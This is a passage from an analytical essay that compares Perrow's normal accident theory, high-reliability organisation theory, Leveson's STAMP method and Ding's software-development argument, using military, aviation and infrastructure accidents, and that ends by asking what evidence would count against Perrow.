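Weick used such evidence to challenge Perrow's fifth premise. If people have absorbed the same assumptions, partly from stories about past trouble, they can act alike even when they act independently. A shared culture can then partly replace central command. The theorists did not assume that people are perfectly rational. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in the blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019), described their belief that good organisations can "compensate for well-known human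 frailties".

Naval aviation has become safer. The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. These totals cover the whole Navy and are not adjusted for how much it flew, so they do not show how much the crews' habits contributed.

#### Were the carriers tightly coupled?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, doubts that these organisations belong in Perrow's category of complex, tightly coupled systems. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out that air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier can delay or divert its aircraft in peacetime, which is when the high-reliability researchers visited. If Leveson is right, the safety of these organisations supports Perrow's advice to loosen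 coupling.

Aborting a carrier landing is almost always safe, so a junior sailor can order it without knowing what is happening elsewhere. At busy airports, by contrast, pilots who abandoned a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. An air defence crew has no comparably safe option, because both firing and holding fire can kill people.

The high-reliability researchers also reported that the organisations they studied had almost complete technical knowledge of their work, and that this work changed slowly. The operator of a frequently updated learned classifier has neither advantage.

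Roberts acknowledges another weakness. Most studies in this field choose organisations because they are, or ought to be, reliable. Without a comparison group, researchers cannot tell whether less reliable organisations have the same habits.

### Sagan's test on nuclear forces

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested both theories on the US nuclear forces during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He meant this as a hard test of Perrow's theory, because the forces had an excellent public safety record and the Defense Department put the risk of an accidental attack at practically zero. The table uses SINTEF's summary of his work.

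| Subject | High-reliability theory | Perrow's theory | What Sagan found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Safety comes first. | Safety competes with other goals. | Official policy stressed avoiding mistakes, but lower-level decisions often favoured readiness for war. |
| Discipline | A strong shared culture produces the right responses. | Intense military discipline conflicts with democratic values. | Extreme discipline could encourage secrecy and cover-ups. |
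| Learning | Organisations learn from accidents and simulations. | Denial and poor reporting cripple learning. | People had strong reasons to hide serious failures. |

One incident in Sagan's book began when a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarms, which were simple conventional automation, also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead triggered the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

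Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. But as Leveson and colleagues observe, readers can take his near misses as proof of either luck or robust defences, since no nuclear weapon went off and somebody did stop the fighters.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen thought the two theories more compatible than Sagan did, according to SINTEF. Perrow never told designers to avoid all redundancy, and the Berkeley group never claimed that its organisations could not fail. Rasmussen worried more that an organisation under commercial pressure might gradually cut back on safeguards it rarely needs and end up operating outside the limits its designers assumed.

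### Leveson's objections to Perrow

Perrow's two axes are hard to measure. Engineers distinguish several kinds of coupling, such as through time, data or control, but Perrow mostly gave examples. He also put whole industries at one point on his chart, although plants in the same industry can have very different designs. He admitted that he might have placed some systems by their accident records and then looked for reasons, and wrote that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity". Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, also calls the concepts ill-defined and says the theory covers very few accidents.

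Leveson and colleagues argue that the chart also predicts accidents poorly. Mining sits fairly low on it but has always been dangerous, while airliners sit in the worst corner and rarely crash. This objection is weaker, because Perrow was predicting one type of accident, not the total number. Rockfalls that every miner understands can kill many people without being that type of accident.

The most important objection in "Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations" is that both Perrow and the Berkeley group confuse reliability with safety. A *reliable* component does what its specification requires, whereas a *safe* system avoids unacceptable losses. In the most likely account of the 1999 loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, the craft's legs extended during descent and caused a brief, normal signal in a sensor. The landing software, which followed hand-written rules, took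 the signal to mean that the craft had landed, so it shut down the engines and the craft crashed. The sensor, the legs and the software had all met their specifications, so making them more reliable would not have helped.

Perrow also considered too few remedies, according to Dulac and colleagues. Redundancy adds complexity, but designers can instead replace a dangerous material, remove an unnecessary connection or fit a plug that goes in only one way. They also don't have to foresee every accident, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing how the ship might sink.

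#### An example of Leveson's method

Leveson treats accidents as failures to control a system's behaviour. Her method, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), starts with a *safety constraint*, a condition that the system must never violate. The analyst then maps who or what enforces the constraint, the model of the system that each controller relies on, and the feedback that keeps that model accurate.

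In a hypothetical example, a program raises a road bridge for ships. One camera counts vehicles driving on, and another counts them driving off. When the counts match, the program treats the bridge as empty. An operator supervises the program under the city's rules. The safety constraint is that the bridge must never rise with anyone on it.

One night, a lorry tows a broken-down car on to the bridge. The first camera counts one vehicle, because its designers wanted it to treat a lorry and trailer as one. The tow rope snaps, the lorry drives off, and the second camera also counts one. The program raises the bridge with the car still on it.

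No component failed, and a second pair of identical cameras would have given the same counts. In Leveson's terms, the program's *process model*, its internal picture of the bridge, was wrong, and no feedback corrected it.

*System safety engineering*, a summary of her 2012 book, describes her two-step procedure for finding such hazards in advance. The analyst first lists the ways poor control could create a hazard, such as raising the bridge too early, and then asks how each could happen. Somebody following these steps might never think of a tow rope, but could still notice that the program never checks the bridge itself and add a sensor that does.

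This answers Perrow's second premise well, since one safeguard can cover many combinations that nobody has foreseen, but it does not refute his first. For example, snow on the new sensor might keep the bridge down in front of a ship that cannot stop. The analyst must also choose the right constraints, and a learned model may have no process model that anyone can read.

The same method can also be applied to institutions. Dulac and colleagues use it to analyse the contamination of drinking water in Walkerton, Ontario, which made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The government had closed a testing laboratory, and the private companies that replaced it had no duty to report bacteria to the ministries responsible, so the ministries lost their feedback on water quality. Leveson and colleagues list further uses in spacecraft design, missile defence and surgery, but do not compare accident rates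 with and without the method.

### Ding's argument about software development

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, looks for causes even earlier, when contractors are writing a weapon's software. In *Machine Failing* he criticises the *waterfall* model, in which developers fix the requirements, design the software, write it and only then let users test it. By then, fundamental changes cost too much. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that traced 70–90% of safety-related decisions to the initial concept stage.

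On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, conventional software with no learned model, correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so the crew had to compare readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had used similar systems in the Vietnam War, had demanded a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s. He recalled that the Navy discussed the written requirements with the developers in a single meeting that lasted a few hours.

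Perrow's theory may explain part of this accident. The airliner's track number may have passed to an American aircraft that was landing elsewhere, so crew members who asked about the old number would have received the wrong aircraft's data. Ding replies that the developers should have foreseen this and added an alert.

The destroyer *John S. McCain* hit a tanker near Singapore in 2017, and ten sailors died. Its conventional steering software let several stations on the ship take control, which confused the crew. The developers had also replaced mechanical controls with touch screens, but crews the Navy surveyed after the accident overwhelmingly preferred mechanical ones.

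Ding contrasts these cases with the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Kessel Run, the US Air Force's software unit, had developed its flight-planning program through repeated trials with users. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the unit made several repairs within 12 hours. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from a single operation, and a software fault there was much less dangerous than one in a missile system. Frequent changes can also introduce faults, and Ding accepts that they may not suit nuclear command systems.

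Ding has stronger evidence that earlier correction was possible in the case of the Patriot. Operational tests had already shown that it could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in the crews' training. Ding concedes that the loss of the F/A-18 fits Perrow's theory better. He attributes it to Patriot radars that operated close together and followed the same aircraft, which produced false missile tracks that developers would have struggled to predict.

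### How Perrow might have answered

Perrow died in 2019, so we can only infer from his writings how he would have replied to Ding. He would probably have accepted most of the evidence but denied that it counted against his theory. Perrow used "normal accident" only for cases in which everyone tries very hard to be safe, and developers who leave a known fault in place have not tried hard enough. He could have added that better development removes the faults users encounter but leaves rare combinations of faults that never occur in testing.

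Perrow might also have asked why contractors would change, since he saw the power of large organisations as a central cause of disasters. Ding himself says that contractors protect profitable contracts based on the waterfall model.

This defence would protect the theory by making it apply to fewer accidents. After most accidents, investigators find a warning that somebody ignored. If every such accident counts as a management failure, hardly any normal accidents remain. For example, in 1984 Perrow expected a major nuclear power disaster within ten years, and Chernobyl followed in 1986. But he did not classify Chernobyl as a normal accident, so it cannot confirm his theory.

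### The theories and the accidents

More than one theory fits most of the accidents in earlier sections, so the table gives the closest.

| Accident | Closest theory |
|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Perrow: trading rules combined in a way that no firm had planned. |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | High reliability: nobody checked the installation or acted on the emails. |
| North American blackout, 2003 | Leveson: without alarms, the operators went on believing that the grid was healthy. |
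| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Leveson: the controls could not keep the voltage within safe limits. |
| Northern Virginia, 2024 | Leveson: the timers and counters worked, but nobody had coordinated them. |
| Tornado, 2003 | Ding: testers had found the fault before the war. |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Perrow: a false track and, in Hawley's account, a misunderstood order combined. |
| Qantas 72, 2008 | Perrow: two data spikes arrived at just the interval that defeated the filter. |
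| USS *Gettysburg*, 2024 | High reliability: the crew had little joint practice and did not challenge the captain enough. |
| San Francisco robotaxis, 2025 | Ding, if his theory extends to civilian services: dispatchers had met the hotline problem six months earlier. |
| Wuhan robotaxis, 2026 | None yet, because the cause is still unpublished. |

Even an accident that nobody foresaw may be preventable the second time. Airbus changed its method after Qantas 72, so the same spikes should no longer cause a dive. Perrow's claim is about the next unforeseen combination of failures, so it is much harder to test.

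### What would count against Perrow?

A system that has run safely for 50 years does not refute the claim that accidents are inevitable, because the claim does not specify when they will happen. An accident-free record also sets only an upper limit on the risk. After *n* years without an accident, a standard statistical rule excludes, with 95% confidence, only yearly risks above about 3/*n*. Leveson and colleagues cite more than 60 years without an accidental nuclear detonation, but that record alone is compatible with a risk of up to about 5% a year.

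A risk above zero does not make an accident inevitable. If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one accident in 300 years is 95%. But if it starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year, the chance that an accident ever happens is just under 10%. Perrow therefore needs to show that organisations cannot keep reducing the risk, a point on which he and the high-reliability theorists disagree. Frequent software changes make his view more plausible, because each change can raise the risk again.

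In one fair test of Perrow's theory, engineers who do not know the accident records would rate the coupling and complexity of many designs. Researchers would then count the accidents caused by several interacting failures. If tightly coupled, complex designs had no more of these accidents per year of operation than simpler ones, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Perrow himself suggested a similar test, using more rigorous concepts and systems he had not yet studied.

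Near misses could provide evidence sooner, because they are more common than accidents. But organisations record them badly, and a rise from 20 reports to 60 may mean either more danger or more honest reporting. It would help to record what kept each one from becoming an accident. If planned safeguards stopped nearly all of them while other safeguards remained in reserve, that would count against Perrow's theory. Frequent rescues by luck or improvisation, like the officer's drive on to the runway at Volk Field, would support it. Automated networks can log every sensor reading and command, so their operators could keep far better records than the nuclear forces did in 1962. Outsiders could use those records to test the theory only if the operators published them.
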